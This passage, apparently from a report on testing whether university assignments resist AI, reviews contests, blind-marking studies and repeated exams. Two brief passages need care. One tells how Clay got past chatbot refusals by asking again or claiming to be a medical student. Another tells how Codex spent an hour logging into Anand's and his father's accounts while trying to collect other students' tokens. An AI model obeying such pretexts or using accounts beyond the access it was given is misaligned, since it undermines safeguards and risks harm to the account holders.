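The size of the error depends on how inconsistent the model is. If it always got a question right or always got it wrong, *p* would be 1 or 0, the top of the fraction would be zero, and one failure would be enough. Real models fall in between. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times each. With the standard prompt, it was right more than half the time on about 47% of the questions, but right every time on only about 30%. So on roughly one question in six, a teacher could have seen the model fail even though it usually gets that question right. Replacing "please answer" with "I order you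 to answer" also moved the success rate on two questions by more than 60 percentage points, in opposite directions, although the average across all the questions barely changed.

GPT-4o is an old model without reasoning, but newer models can be inconsistent too. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), several models attempted the same eight programming contests three times. MiniMax-M2's average rating, on a scale like the one used for chess players, fell from 1832 in the first run to 1503 in the second and 1483 in the third. Kimi K2's three averages were within 30 points of each other. One failed attempt is therefore stronger evidence of what a model can't do when the model performs consistently.

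A model that fails a question can also succeed with a different prompt. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) tested GPT-4 on questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, using eight prompting strategies. The model answered 65.8% of the questions correctly on average, but 85.1% with at least one strategy. More than half of the questions it failed with a typical strategy were therefore answered correctly with another. A student using the model would still have to recognise the right answer, so 85.1% overestimates the mark they would get.

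### A trial that recorded effort

A teacher can learn more by recording how much work it takes to get a model to solve each question. Anand (2026), in *TDS Jan 2026 ROE*, did this on the morning of a remote data science exam. ChatGPT solved five of the 13 draft questions from a single paste. For another four, he had to supply a file, an image or the page's source code, and two needed some nudging. ChatGPT refused one question on ethical grounds, then tried it after Anand reframed it. He was slow to carry out the steps, and he gave the question to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which solved it in ten and a half minutes.

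The last question asked students to collect tokens from each other. Codex worked on it for an hour, logging into Anand's accounts and his father's, before giving up. The obstacle was access, since the tokens belonged to other students.

Anand's trial was good evidence of what the tools could do, but it predicted students' results poorly. Only 9 of 430 students solved one of the questions that ChatGPT had answered from a single paste, whereas 132 had some success with the tokens. About 100 never clicked the exam's "Ask AI" button, though they may have used AI in other ways. Anand had expected groups with coding agents to get full marks in 10 to 15 minutes. He concluded that with AI "no one knows what's easy or hard", and advised students to try for themselves.

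### The AutomatED challenge

In spring 2023, a professor told Graham Clay, a philosopher who writes the teaching newsletter AutomatED, that assignments requiring several drafts were fairly safe because using AI for each draft would be too much work. Clay replied with a public challenge, *Believe Your Assignment is AI-Immune?*, inviting professors to send in written assignments they thought AI couldn't do.

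Clay had one hour for each assignment and could use only publicly available tools. AI had to write every sentence, and he could change only the formatting. Professors had to provide their marking rubric in advance, which made it harder to invent new criteria after seeing the answer. The rules excluded oral exams, handwritten work and assignments in several linked parts.

The announcement also promised that people with suitable training would do the same assignments, and that professors wouldn't know which answers came from AI. But the professors' comments in the first two published cases show they knew they were marking AI work. When Clay relaunched the challenge that summer in AutomatED's *Got an AI-Immune Assignment?*, the rules no longer mentioned human answers or blind marking.

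The first case, described in detail in *AI-Immunity Challenge* (Clay, 2023), was a take-home clinical research exam from Mark Fedyk of the University of California, Davis. Students had to invent four research projects that broke an ethical standard, alter them to break a different one, and then repair them. One repaired project had to satisfy the university's ethics board and still cause "at least a modest amount of evil". Fedyk had briefly tried the exam on chatbots, which generally refused on ethical grounds. Clay got past the refusals by asking again or adding that he was a medical student.

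He knew nothing about clinical research and finished in 56 minutes using the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. The answer barely passed. The class average was 98 out of 100, though the students were advanced PhD students and doctors in specialist training. Fedyk said the AI answer had much less clinical detail than theirs and some obvious comprehension errors.

Clay then redid the first question with GPT-4, using Fedyk's explanation of what counted as clinical detail, which is feedback few students get before submitting. Fedyk gave the new answer about 89 and said he probably wouldn't have suspected AI. He still found implausible details, such as a placebo in a pain study, where researchers would normally compare a new drug with an existing one. Because Clay changed both the model and the prompt, either could explain the large improvement.

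In the second case, AutomatED's *Why We Failed to "Plagiarize" an Economics Project with AI*, the professor won. Marina Adshade of the University of British Columbia had predicted this, saying, "Personally I think AI will lose this one." Her students had to choose a novel, form an economic hypothesis from its themes, and find five recent economics papers to support it. They also had to explain each paper's data and methods and include screenshots of the relevant passages.

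ChatGPT did well on the novel and the hypothesis, but when Clay asked for five papers, it invented them. GPT-4 did no better, and researchers have since measured the same fault in newer models. Clay then used Consensus, an AI search tool, which found five real papers on Nigeria's economy. Adshade objected that none of them covered women or social mobility, which the hypothesis was partly about. The tools Clay used to analyse the papers also copied sentences from them, which she said would have earned a real student a zero for plagiarism.

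Some of these problems would have been easy to fix. Clay later had AI tools paraphrase the copied passages, and the plagiarism checker Turnitin found far fewer matches. He lost marks for missing screenshots because his own rules allowed only text, although the tools had told him where to find the passages. The irrelevant papers were a more serious failure, but a student who knew some economics could have noticed the mismatch by reading the abstracts. Adshade predicted the result correctly, but the trial doesn't establish that current students would find her task hard to complete with AI.

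The third case, AutomatED's *What We Learned from an AI-Driven Assignment on Plato*, tested an assignment by Garrett Pendergraft of Pepperdine University. Students had to train a character on the chatbot platform Character.ai to talk like Thrasymachus, who argues with Socrates in Plato's *Republic*, and then write a reflection on training it. A Plato expert who was neither the author nor the contestant marked the results. Clay got 56 with GPT-4 and 50 with Claude 2. A student who had agreed to cheat with GPT-3.5 got 22, and an excellent student working without AI help got 81.

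Even a student that good got only 81, so the AI scores partly reflect difficulty in the platform or the task, and Pendergraft decided to drop the requirement to imitate the character's personality. The gap between 56 and 22 also suggests that the person using the AI matters a lot, although Clay had a better model as well. The expert thought both of Clay's reflections were dreadful and full of "fluff", but Clay had run out of time by then. The cheating student spent 30 minutes on the reflection and did better on it with a weaker model. The one-hour limit was reasonable for a contest, but it made a shortage of time look like a weakness in the models.

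The three published cases probably make assignments look more resistant than the full set would. Clay wrote in the relaunch announcement that AI had easily completed several other submissions, which he left out because they offered less insight. Teachers' private trials have the opposite problem, since evidence that a tip failed is the most likely to disappear.

A further round in 2024, described in AutomatED's *Believe Your Assignment Can't be Completed with AI?*, fixed some of the weaknesses. An independent expert would mark the work, and a C or worse would count as a loss for AutomatED, so mark *P* was set in advance. AutomatED does not seem to have published results from this round.

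### Clay's forecasts

Clay also predicted which obstacles would disappear. He offered his tips for making the assignments harder only "for the next few months", and few other guides set a time limit.

In 2023 he recommended very recent books and unusual course materials, but his clearest forecast was that this advice would lose much of its value once large companies let users upload documents to their best models. Even free ChatGPT now accepts files. In Anand's trial, three years after the forecast, a model needed little more than the right file or source code to answer four of the questions. Clay was also right to suggest that asking students to quote exact passages would help only for a while, since a model can search an uploaded document.

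He expected errors of comprehension, inference and repetition to become less common during 2023. The improved clinical answer was some evidence for this, but testing the forecast would have required giving later models the same exam with the same prompts, which AutomatED does not seem to have done.

Clay thought professors would do better to rely on the standards of their field than on unique content. The evidence from the database module is mixed. As he would have expected, the tools in 2026 still missed conceptual distinctions that specialists cared about. But the team also still found local scenarios and invented database layouts useful, at least when the testers used generic prompts, since a model can misread a detail even in material it has.

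### Penn State's Cheat-a-thon

The Center for Socially Responsible Artificial Intelligence (CSRAI) at Penn State ran a much larger contest from 3 March to 6 April 2025. Faculty at US universities sent in questions they thought students would struggle to answer with AI, each with an answer that would earn full marks. Students then had a week to answer them using only AI, without search engines, Wikipedia or libraries, and could submit as many answers as they liked, according to Thiruselvam (2025), in *Penn State Set To Host ‘Cheat-A-Thon’ Showcasing AI’s Integration Into Academia*.

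CSRAI's *Cheat-a-thon* page records 66 questions from 37 faculty members and 451 answers from 33 students. Prizes totaled $10,000. Five faculty members won $1,000 each for the questions with the lowest average grades, and ten students won prizes for the most correct answers, according to Penn State's *Competition shows not all exam questions can be correctly answered using AI*. Markers used rubrics the faculty provided.

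Four of the student winners, interviewed for Government Technology's *Penn State's 'Cheat-a-Thon' Pinpoints Strengths, Weaknesses of AI*, estimated that about half of the answers were reasonable on the first try. This surprised them because faculty had chosen the questions to defeat AI. The estimate gives only a rough idea of the success rate, because it comes from successful contestants' memories and "reasonable" is not a grade.

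Most of them pasted in the question and then decided whether the answer needed more work. David Zhu, who came third, gave one model the question as text and another a screenshot of it, and when they disagreed he showed one model's reasoning to the other. Bryan Shabroski, who shared first place, wrote a program in about five minutes that sent each question to Claude, asked Claude in a new chat to check the answer, and saved everything in a Word file. He had to do only five of the 66 questions by hand. The whole set took him five hours, including review, which is more effort than most teachers would put into testing their own homework.

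The students had most trouble with visual and design work. Models often misread numbers in graphs, a weakness that later tests have measured more carefully. They did better if the student described the graph in words, so reading the graph was at least part of the difficulty. The models also struggled with the nine-dot puzzle, which asks for four connected straight lines that pass through every dot in a three-by-three grid. Some of the lines must extend outside the grid. The puzzle is famous, so a model could have been trained on the solution and still failed to turn it into a correct drawing.

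Three of the five winning faculty members were engineers. One, Ihab Ragai, joked that AI got only 20% to 40% right on his exams. Another, Nasibeh Zohrabi, said that AI usually falls short on open-ended or multistep circuit problems where students have to show their thinking. It is still unclear whether engineering was especially hard for AI. The published results don't break the questions down by subject, and if engineers submitted more than half of them, three winners out of five would be unremarkable.

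CSRAI's page lists the winners but not the scores for individual questions, and neither the university's announcement nor Government Technology gives the average grade for any question. The lowest average could have been 5% or 60%. Some questions will always score lowest, however good the models are, so a prize shows that a question was harder than others in the contest but doesn't show that AI would fail it.

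The averages may also depend heavily on a few people. The four students interviewed each attempted all 66 questions. If they submitted an answer to each, they supplied 264 of the 451 answers, or about 59%, which leaves an average of fewer than three answers per question from everyone else.

A question can also have a low average score even though some students solved it. Nikolas Siapoutis, from the University of Pittsburgh's statistics department, wrote one of the five hardest questions, yet both first-place students scored 100% in statistics. If the organisers classed his question as statistics and both students answered it, they got full marks on a question that most of the others got wrong. To support its headline, that AI can't correctly answer all exam questions, the announcement would need evidence about the best answers as well as the average ones.

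### What contests add and lack

Both contests were better than a typical private trial because people other than the question writers tried to solve the questions and had a reason to keep going after a bad first answer. Rubrics written in advance also gave the marker less freedom. The Cheat-a-thon paid both sides, which gave faculty an incentive to find questions that were hard in practice and students an incentive to solve them. But the student prizes went to those with the most correct answers, which rewarded getting through many questions quickly over spending a day on one difficult graph.

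The contests cannot show how much university work AI can do, because professors chose which questions to send, and those who enter such a contest may be unusually confident or unusually interested in AI. An estimate for a whole course would need a random sample of its assignments. Including ordinary questions from the same courses would also help test the professors' predictions. If AI did equally badly on both kinds, the professors would have shown no special skill at spotting its weaknesses.

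Choosing winning questions by their low scores probably also overstates how hard they are. The five hardest Cheat-a-thon questions had the lowest average scores among 66, with about seven answers each, so chance as well as difficulty probably lowered some of those averages. A second group of students using the same models would probably do better on those five. The same effect occurs in research benchmarks that keep only the questions a model fails.

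Teachers would learn much more from a retest of the questions on later models. CSRAI had the questions, model answers and rubrics needed for one, but in its next contest, the *Teach-a-thon* (November 2025 to February 2026), it asked Penn State faculty to show how they had adapted their teaching to AI. Vikash Gayah, one of the engineers who won in 2025, had said he expected language models to "catch up" in "the very near future". Giving his winning question to a current model would be a simple way to check his prediction.

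## Blind marking of AI answers among student work

In most teachers' trials and contests, the person marking the answer knows that AI wrote it. Researchers can remove the bias this causes by mixing AI answers into real student work without telling the markers which are which. They can also compare the AI's mark with the students' marks to see whether it is high or low for the class.

These studies can measure both the mark an answer earns and whether the marker suspects AI. One ChatGPT essay might earn a first but arouse suspicion because of its American spelling, while another might earn 45 and look like any weak student's work. Teachers care about both measures, since a low mark or a high risk of discovery could deter students from using AI. But only the mark is evidence of whether the model can do the task, so an essay that earns a high mark doesn't show a weakness in the model, even if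 the marker suspects AI.

Studies also differ in how much the markers know. In some, the markers did not know an experiment was under way. In others, they knew that some of the work came from AI, which lets researchers ask them to guess which but may change how they mark.

### Thirty-two courses in January 2023

*Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test at New York University Abu Dhabi. Lecturers from 32 courses each supplied ten text-only questions and, for each question, three randomly chosen student answers. The researchers had ChatGPT write three more answers to each question. Three graders per course, such as teaching assistants and PhD students, then marked all six answers in random order against a rubric and model solutions. The lecturers were instructed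 not to tell the graders that AI was involved.

The paper is inconsistent about its main result. The results section lists nine courses where ChatGPT did about as well as the students or better, but the discussion says 12. By either count, students did better in most courses. "About as well" means only that a statistical test did not find ChatGPT's scores significantly lower, and with ten questions per course, such a test can easily miss a modest gap.

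The lecturers also classified their questions by the knowledge and thinking each one required. ChatGPT beat the students only on questions of factual knowledge, but it came closer to them on the most demanding questions than on the intermediate ones. On questions that required creating something new, it averaged 7.5 and the students 7.9. These results support the common belief that AI handles recall well, but not the belief that it falls further behind as a task demands more thought. The widest gap was in mathematics, followed by trick questions.

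These results mainly reflect ChatGPT's ability, because the rules excluded questions with images or attachments, the most obvious material it couldn't access. They are less informative about long projects, because no question could exceed two paragraphs. The gap in mathematics applies to the ChatGPT of January 2023, which was not a reasoning model, and doesn't describe current systems.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether software could detect ChatGPT's answers, but did not ask the graders whether they suspected any. OpenAI's detector missed 49% of ChatGPT's answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the students'. After the researchers ran ChatGPT's answers through a paraphrasing tool, the detector missed 98%.

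### Invented students at Reading

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) put AI answers through a university's real marking process. In summer 2023 they created accounts for 33 invented psychology students at the University of Reading and entered them for take-home exams in five modules. The markers did not know about the study until afterwards.

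The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a standard prompt that asked for references and a certain length. They didn't improve or discard any answers, though they deleted reference lists and lightly formatted the essays. When an essay was too short, they told GPT-4 to continue and joined the pieces without adding a transition. Each short-answer submission had four answers of up to 200 words, and each essay submission was one 1,500-word essay.

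| Module | Exam type | Student submissions | AI submissions | AI submissions flagged | Typical AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, first module | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 | Above the students' |
| Year 1, second module | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 | Above, by nearly a full degree class |
| Year 2, first module | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 | Above the students' |
| Year 2, second module | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 | Above the students' |
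| Year 3 | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 | Below the students' |

On average, the AI submissions scored just over half a degree class, or about five percentage points, higher than the students'. Only 16% of student submissions beat the typical AI mark in their module.

The final-year result is consistent with GPT-4 struggling with more abstract work, but Scarfe and colleagues were wary of drawing that conclusion from three essays. The essay format alone doesn't explain the result, because GPT-4 beat the second-year students on an essay exam. The researchers also didn't make the final-year exam especially hard for the model. One question asked students to find a well-designed object and include a picture of it, and the researchers chose a revolving door for GPT-4.

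Those three essays also affect the paper's best-known figure, an 83.4% chance that the AI submissions would outperform students. For each module, the researchers drew as many student submissions at random as there were AI ones, compared the medians, and repeated this 100,000 times. The AI submissions had the higher median in nearly every draw in four modules and in 19% of draws in the final-year one. The unweighted average of those five results is about 83%, so the module with three AI essays seems to count as much as a module with 16 submissions.

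Markers flagged four of the 63 AI submissions, or 6%, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. They had guidance on signs of misconduct, such as answers that seem too good to be true, and nearly all of them knew about the threat from ChatGPT. The low rate doesn't show that AI text is impossible to recognise, because markers have good reasons not to accuse anyone on a hunch. People who are actively looking for AI may catch more of it, but they may also wrongly flag more students' own work.

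Real students sat these exams at home with internet access, and the researchers think many probably used AI too. The comparison group may therefore have included some answers written by GPT-4.

### The Open University's 59 questions

The Open University ran a broader study between March and July 2024, funded by the awarding organisation NCFE. According to *Developing robust assessment in the light of Generative AI developments*, a summary by eSTEeM, the university's centre for scholarship in science and technology teaching, the researchers chose 59 questions of 17 types. The types included essays, numerical answers, reflections on work and pieces for a particular audience. The questions came from 17 disciplines and four levels, from pre-university Access courses to the third year of a degree.

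For each question, one of 43 markers graded eight scripts and noted any that looked AI-generated. The marker then took a short online course on recognising AI text and graded eight different scripts. Across all questions, markers graded 944 scripts. Each batch of eight contained five student scripts and three AI scripts. Markers knew to look for AI scripts but not how many there were.

AI answers passed on 58 of the 59 questions, according to NCFE's *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University*. Their marks were particularly high at the pre-university level and fell at each level after that. The subject made no difference to how well AI did. Advance HE's *Assessment practices and student behaviours surrounding Generative AI* describes an earlier exercise at The Open University, in which markers graded 90 anonymous computing scripts and every ChatGPT script for an undergraduate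 module passed.

The one exception in 2024 was an "activity plan", a role-play in which students acted as consultants and had to apply tools taught in the module. Every AI script failed it. eSTEeM notes that the marking guidance was specific and rigorously applied. With one marker and six AI scripts, nobody can tell how much of the failure was due to the task and how much to the strictness of the marking. The scripts may also have failed because the model had no access to the module materials. Two members of the project team and a manager at NCFE explain in FE News' *How generative AI could improve rather than threaten assessment* that the Open University keeps these materials behind a paywall, and that AI scripts commonly failed to use them. Giving the model the relevant chapter and marking its new answers would help show whether access was the problem.

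Lenient marking may partly explain some of the 58 passes, as strict marking may have for the only fail. A pass at a British university usually takes only 40%, and markers using vague criteria can give marks to an answer that sounds right, as happened with Kenny's crocheted dog. Comparing AI marks with student marks, as at Reading, partly solves this problem because a lenient marker raises both. The comparison doesn't help if the marker is lenient specifically about fluent, well-organised prose, which is where a language model gains most.

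### "Most robust" and false accusations

The Open University team named four types of question as more robust: the activity plan, writing for a specified audience, observation by the learner, and reflection on work practice. The team looked for types where AI got low marks and where markers caught it without accusing many more students. These types are only relatively robust, since AI could still pass the last three.

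A ranking that combines marks with how easily AI text was spotted can help a university decide which assignments to replace first, but it is hard to use as a record of what models fail at. An assignment type could rank as AI-resistant because AI text was easy to spot, even if the text was good enough for a decent mark. The ranking might also change if the model were given the module materials, since its answers might then score higher and look less suspicious.

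The training made markers considerably better at spotting AI scripts, except at the pre-university level. It also led to a large increase in false accusations. Markers said they began to see the signs of AI everywhere, including in student scripts, and checking for them added substantially to their workload. AI scripts did show these signs, but so did weaker students' work. One marker said AI tended to give both sides of an argument and never reach a conclusion, whereas students just failed to argue convincingly.

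False accusations matter more in an ordinary class than in the experiment, where three scripts in eight came from AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that trained markers flag 80% of AI scripts and 20% of student scripts. In a batch of eight, they would on average flag 2.4 AI scripts and one student script, so about 71% of their suspicions would be correct. In a class of 100 where ten students used AI, they would flag eight of the ten and 18 of the other 90, so only 31% of their suspicions would be correct.

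NCFE concludes that detection may not be feasible and that universities should redesign their questions instead. The evidence supports the conclusion about detection better than the one about redesign. The study identified question types on which AI did worse, but it didn't rewrite any questions and test whether AI marks fell.

### Personal reflection

Rosenberg told Education Week in February 2023 that AI had difficulty faking highly personal writing. In a May 2023 paper, Li and colleagues tested a similar claim using pharmacy students' reflections on a learning experience. *Is reflective writing a valid summative assessment in the era of GenAI?* (Furzer and Newton, 2026) describes that paper and 17 other publications on AI and reflection in the health professions.

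On a six-point scale, 45 reflections by ChatGPT averaged 4.3 and 45 by students averaged 2.9. The difference is large, about one standard deviation, and ChatGPT scored higher on every criterion. The students had written theirs before ChatGPT existed, so their work could not have contained AI text. However, the researchers tried nine ways of prompting, probably more than most students would. Furzer and Newton also warn that it was unclear whether the markers knew who had written what, so this result, the best known on reflection, may not have come from blind marking.

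No later publication in the review repeats that comparison of marks. Most are surveys of AI use or discuss AI as an aid to reflection, and only a few tested whether people or software can tell AI reflections from human ones. Wraith and colleagues (2025) found that 28 medical educators couldn't reliably tell four student reflections from four written by Microsoft's Copilot. Brondani and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in dentistry, where three experienced instructors were right about 85% of the time. But those reflections were deliberately generic and in the third person, and nobody graded their quality.

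Nabasenja and colleagues (2025) graded AI reflections on clinical placements in radiography. GPT-4o's work met professional standards and scored best for clarity and structure, but worst for depth and insight. Markers called it superficial and short on empathy. The sample was very small and the markers weren't blind, so they may have found a lack of feeling because they expected it from a machine. Kaliterna and colleagues (2024) counted words instead and found that AI essays on ethical dilemmas contained more emotional language than medical students' essays did, though using emotional words is different from having insight. Detection software also flagged 34% of the student essays in that study as partly or wholly AI-written, a problem that now affects any new comparison.

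The prediction that AI could not write an acceptable personal reflection looks to have been false from the start, or almost from the start. A narrower prediction, that AI reflections lack depth unless someone supplies the details, is still plausible. The Open University result fits this, because the team considered reflection on work practice more robust only if the question demanded evidence of specific examples. But a model can invent examples, and the marker often can't check them. Some courses have since dropped written reflection.

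### Realistic workplace tasks

"Authentic" tasks, which resemble professional work, were a popular response to ChatGPT, and the Open University team recommended them again after its study. *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments* (Kofinas, Tsay and Pike, 2025) tested six assignments from two British business schools. The researchers rated two assignments built on case studies and scenarios high for realism, two literature reviews low, and the other two in between.

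For each assignment, the researchers took three pieces of past student work: one that had failed, one with a mark in the fifties and one with a first. They used ChatGPT 3.5 to make an altered version of each and to write a seventh piece from scratch. For the seventh, they played the role of a "mischievous" student and allowed themselves 90 minutes. Four pairs of markers then graded 21 pieces each, knowing that some had been made with AI.

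The six pieces written entirely by AI got marks between 55 and 70. All passed, including those for the realistic assignments, even though the model was already old when the paper came out. The study is too small to show whether realism lowered ChatGPT's marks slightly, since each assignment had only one piece written entirely by AI. None of the tasks took place in a real workplace or put students in direct contact with professionals, so the result is evidence against written case studies as a defence, but not against placements or live projects with a client.

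The four pairs' guesses about whether AI had been involved were correct in 33%, 33%, 43% and 86% of cases. An "unsure" counted as wrong, so the low figures don't necessarily mean that those pairs guessed worse than chance. One of the pairs at 33% was unsure about 14 pieces and, with some help from the researchers, right about the other seven. The most successful pair included a module leader who had taught small groups of about 20, so knowing the course and its students may have helped. On the six pieces that AI had written from scratch, the four pairs between them said "yes" five times, "unsure" four times and "no" three times.

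Suspicion may also have affected the marks. Three of the four marking pairs gave only 52 to 62 to the student work that had originally earned a first. Kofinas and colleagues suspect that markers unconsciously took marks off anything that seemed "too perfect". Regression to the mean could also explain the drop, since the researchers chose those pieces for their high marks. The markers may also have been stricter overall, since the pieces originally in the fifties now averaged about 48. A second group of markers who hadn't heard about the AI would have helped separate these explanations.

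If the suspicion effect is real, the Open University's markers could have given AI scripts slightly lower marks than unsuspecting markers would have, because they were also looking for AI while they graded. One marker in the business school study described a bias in the other direction. The marker said an assignment with the right parts and "buzzwords" is easy to tick off against a mental list while "missing the substance".

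By 2026, The Open University was telling staff to assume that students have access to powerful AI tools when they design any assessment.

### Newer models and fuller prompts

Publication takes so long that a blind-marking study can test an older model than its date suggests. The business school paper came out in March 2025 but tested the model behind the original ChatGPT. Hunt and Di Miceli (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of 3 Large Language Models in Higher Education*, report more recent data. They gave essay questions in biomedical science and computer science education to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in April 2024 and again in February 2026. Two people scored each essay without seeing each other's scores.

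Overall, the scores didn't differ significantly between 2024 and 2026. The essays on computer science education improved, though the reported statistics imply that this finding is based on only 12 essays. Complaints about a lack of critical analysis were common in 2024 and seem to have been less common in 2026. ChatGPT and Copilot also got worse at writing to length, producing about three-quarters of the words requested, although a student could ask for more.

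These results don't show that AI made little progress in those two years. Hunt and Di Miceli tested free versions, which are not the best models, and they wrote the prompts and scored the essays themselves. They included no student essays, so they knew that AI had written everything they scored, and their marks can't be compared with what students would have got.

The most relevant recent evidence on whether markers would suspect AI answers comes from outside education. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had people hold short text conversations with a human and an AI system, then pick out the human. When suitably prompted, three AI systems passed as the human at least half the time. A marker has more text to examine in an essay than in a short chat, but can't ask questions.

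Prompting also affects marks. Reading's researchers used one standard prompt and submitted whatever came back, which was sensible for a test of careless cheating. A student who pasted in the lecture notes, asked for criticism of the draft and rewrote the weak parts would probably have done better. A study with one model and little prompting is therefore much better at refuting a predicted weakness than at confirming it. ChatGPT 3.5's passes on business case studies still count against the claim that AI can't do realistic written tasks, but GPT-4's low marks on three final-year essays in 2023 show very little about what a student could get from AI now. To find that out, researchers would need to give a newer model the same questions, as some have tried with exams in law and algorithms.

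## The same exams given to successive models

The most direct way to find out whether a weakness lasts is to give a newer model an exam that an older one failed. If the newer model passes, the weakness is gone, at least for those questions. If the two models take different exams, a difference in their results could have other explanations.

The questions, the marker, the grading curve and the prompt should stay the same for each model. New questions may be easier, and a new marker may be more generous. A curve sets grades by how the rest of the class did, so the same answers can get a different grade in a different class. The prompt can matter as much as any of these. Martinez (2024) re-examined GPT-4's widely reported score on the US bar exam and found problems with how the essays were marked, as well as a significant effect of prompting on the multiple-choice results.

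Once an exam and its answers are online, they can end up in the training data of later models. A later model given the same exam may then repeat an answer it could not have worked out. A tester can check the model's training cutoff, keep the exam offline, or write a new exam of the same kind, though the new one may be easier or harder.

### Bryan Caplan's midterms

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan reported that ChatGPT had earned a D on his labour economics midterm from the previous autumn. In *AI Bet!*, he wrote that at least 95% of new technologies promise far too much and underdeliver, and he doubted that AI would be an exception. He bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 on it.

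The terms of the bet are more precise than almost any published advice on AI-resistant assignments. By 30 January 2029, an AI system that Barnett chooses will take Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each. The terms leave open only which tools the system may use. Caplan will mark the exams as he would a student's, and Barnett wins if the system gets at least an A-minus on five of the six. Barnett can appeal to another economist if he thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair.

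About three months later, a reader named Collin Gray gave the same midterm to GPT-4. It scored 73 out of 100, Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. An A started at 60, and the score would have been the fourth highest in the class. The earlier D meant 25 to 34 points, so the score had more than doubled. Caplan wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He based this forecast on how new technologies usually progress, which is a poor guide to the speed of an unusual one. He didn't concede the bet, but he put his chance of winning at 10–15%.

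GPT-4 got full marks on the two questions about what particular authors had argued. It did worse on two questions that required applying basic theory, getting 3 out of 10 for working out what licensing does to car mechanics' wages and 4 out of 10 for a question about credit markets and education. Even without the two questions about authors, it would have scored 53 out of 80, or 66%, which is above the A threshold.

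Caplan was lenient in places. One question asked for a clearly labelled diagram. GPT-4 said it couldn't draw one and described it in 12 sentences, though the instructions asked for four to six. Caplan took off three of the 20 points, but for a different mistake. However, he had bet money that AI would do badly, so any bias in his marking probably ran against GPT-4. Its score was 13 points above the cutoff for an A, so a somewhat stricter marker would probably have given it an A too.

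Caplan first thought that GPT-4 had been trained on his blog post about the original exam. Friends assured him it hadn't, and the model's September 2021 cutoff came a year before he set the questions. He still wanted to check, so he gave GPT-4 the midterm for a course he had never taught before. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class. The exam is headed "Fall 2023", but readers of another economist's blog were already linking to the result that April.

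GPT-4 can't have memorised answers to the new exam, but it could have memorised Caplan's opinions, since he has published a great deal and two of the six questions ask how he explains something. One sceptical reader called the exam a test of "guessing the teacher's password". The marks don't fit that explanation well, because GPT-4 got 83% on the two questions about Caplan's views and 82% on the other four. Its only perfect score was for a calculation about when a pandemic measure stops being worth its cost. It did worst on universal basic income, where its answer was much milder than Caplan's view.

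The second exam supports GPT-4's A, but it can't confirm how much the models had improved, because Caplan reports no score on it for the older ChatGPT.

### Steven Landsburg's exam

In the same spring, Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester got a very different result with questions from his second-year economics finals. *ChatGPT fails economics*, a post on his blog The Big Questions, reported that the older ChatGPT scored zero. Readers suggested trying a newer model, and one of them submitted the nine questions to GPT-4. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, Landsburg (2023) gave it four points out of 90, compared with a median of about 75% for his students. He concluded that his students could stop worrying about AI overtaking them "anytime soon". Barnett also offered him a bet.

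Landsburg's questions start from a familiar situation and add a condition that changes the usual answer. In one, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears, both at the same price, and the buyer likes them equally. Which purchase is better for society? GPT-4 chose the pear, reasoning that monopolies are inefficient. But a monopolist charges more than it costs to produce one more apple, while competition pushes the price of a pear down to its cost. If the prices are equal, the apple must be cheaper to produce, so buying it uses fewer resources.

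In another question, 100 people queue each day for raspberries at a controlled price. The government gives them free coffee, which costs it $1 a cup and which they value at 75 cents. GPT-4 multiplied the 25-cent difference by 100 people and got a social cost of $25. Landsburg's answer is $100, because free coffee makes queuing more attractive, so the wait grows until it cancels out the coffee's benefit. One reader thought many economists with PhDs would miss this. Landsburg's students had taken a course that taught this kind of reasoning, which partly explains why they did so much better than GPT-4.

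Landsburg's marking was also stricter than Caplan's. In a question about an amusement park, GPT-4 correctly calculated the profit without a fence, but Landsburg gave no credit for it because students should know how to do that before they enrol. He also left necessary conditions out of two questions when he replaced graphs with equations for the chatbot. His answer to one of these, about families leaving a town when its grocers form a monopoly, used the wrong monopoly price. At the right price, all 20 families would leave, not four as he had said. GPT-4's answer was still wrong, because it set the monopoly's price equal to its cost and never gave a number of families.

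Readers reran some of the questions on the same model, GPT-4. One got the right answer about the apple twice in a row by telling it to consider only this particular purchase and to calculate step by step. Landsburg suspected that GPT-4 had found his blog post, but the reader replied that it had no web access. The instruction to consider only this purchase gives away much of the twist, so the result is weak evidence that a student who didn't already half know the answer could get it from GPT-4. When another reader reran the grocery question, GPT-4 found the right monopoly price but still didn't say how many families would leave.

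Giving the nine questions to a current model would take a few minutes, but a high score would be hard to interpret because the model may have seen the answers in training. The questions, Landsburg's answers and more than 100 readers' comments have been online since April 2023. A fair retest would need new questions with the same kind of twist.

### Two models on one algorithms exam

A third-year algorithms course at ETH Zurich provides a better-controlled comparison. Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, gave two take-home exams to GPT-4o and to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI released the two models four months apart, in May and September 2024. Students had two weeks to complete each exam's four exercises, which typically required designing an algorithm and proving that it works.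 The graders marked the AI answers among more than 120 student submissions per exam, without knowing about the experiment.

| Exam | Pass mark | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 46%, better than 18% of students | 62%, better than 36% of students |
| Second | 60% | 56%, better than 6% of students | 92%, better than 58% of students |

GPT-4o missed the pass mark by four points both times. The questions, prompts and marking procedure were the same for both models, so the difference is most likely due to the model. However, there were only eight exercises, with one submitted answer from each model.

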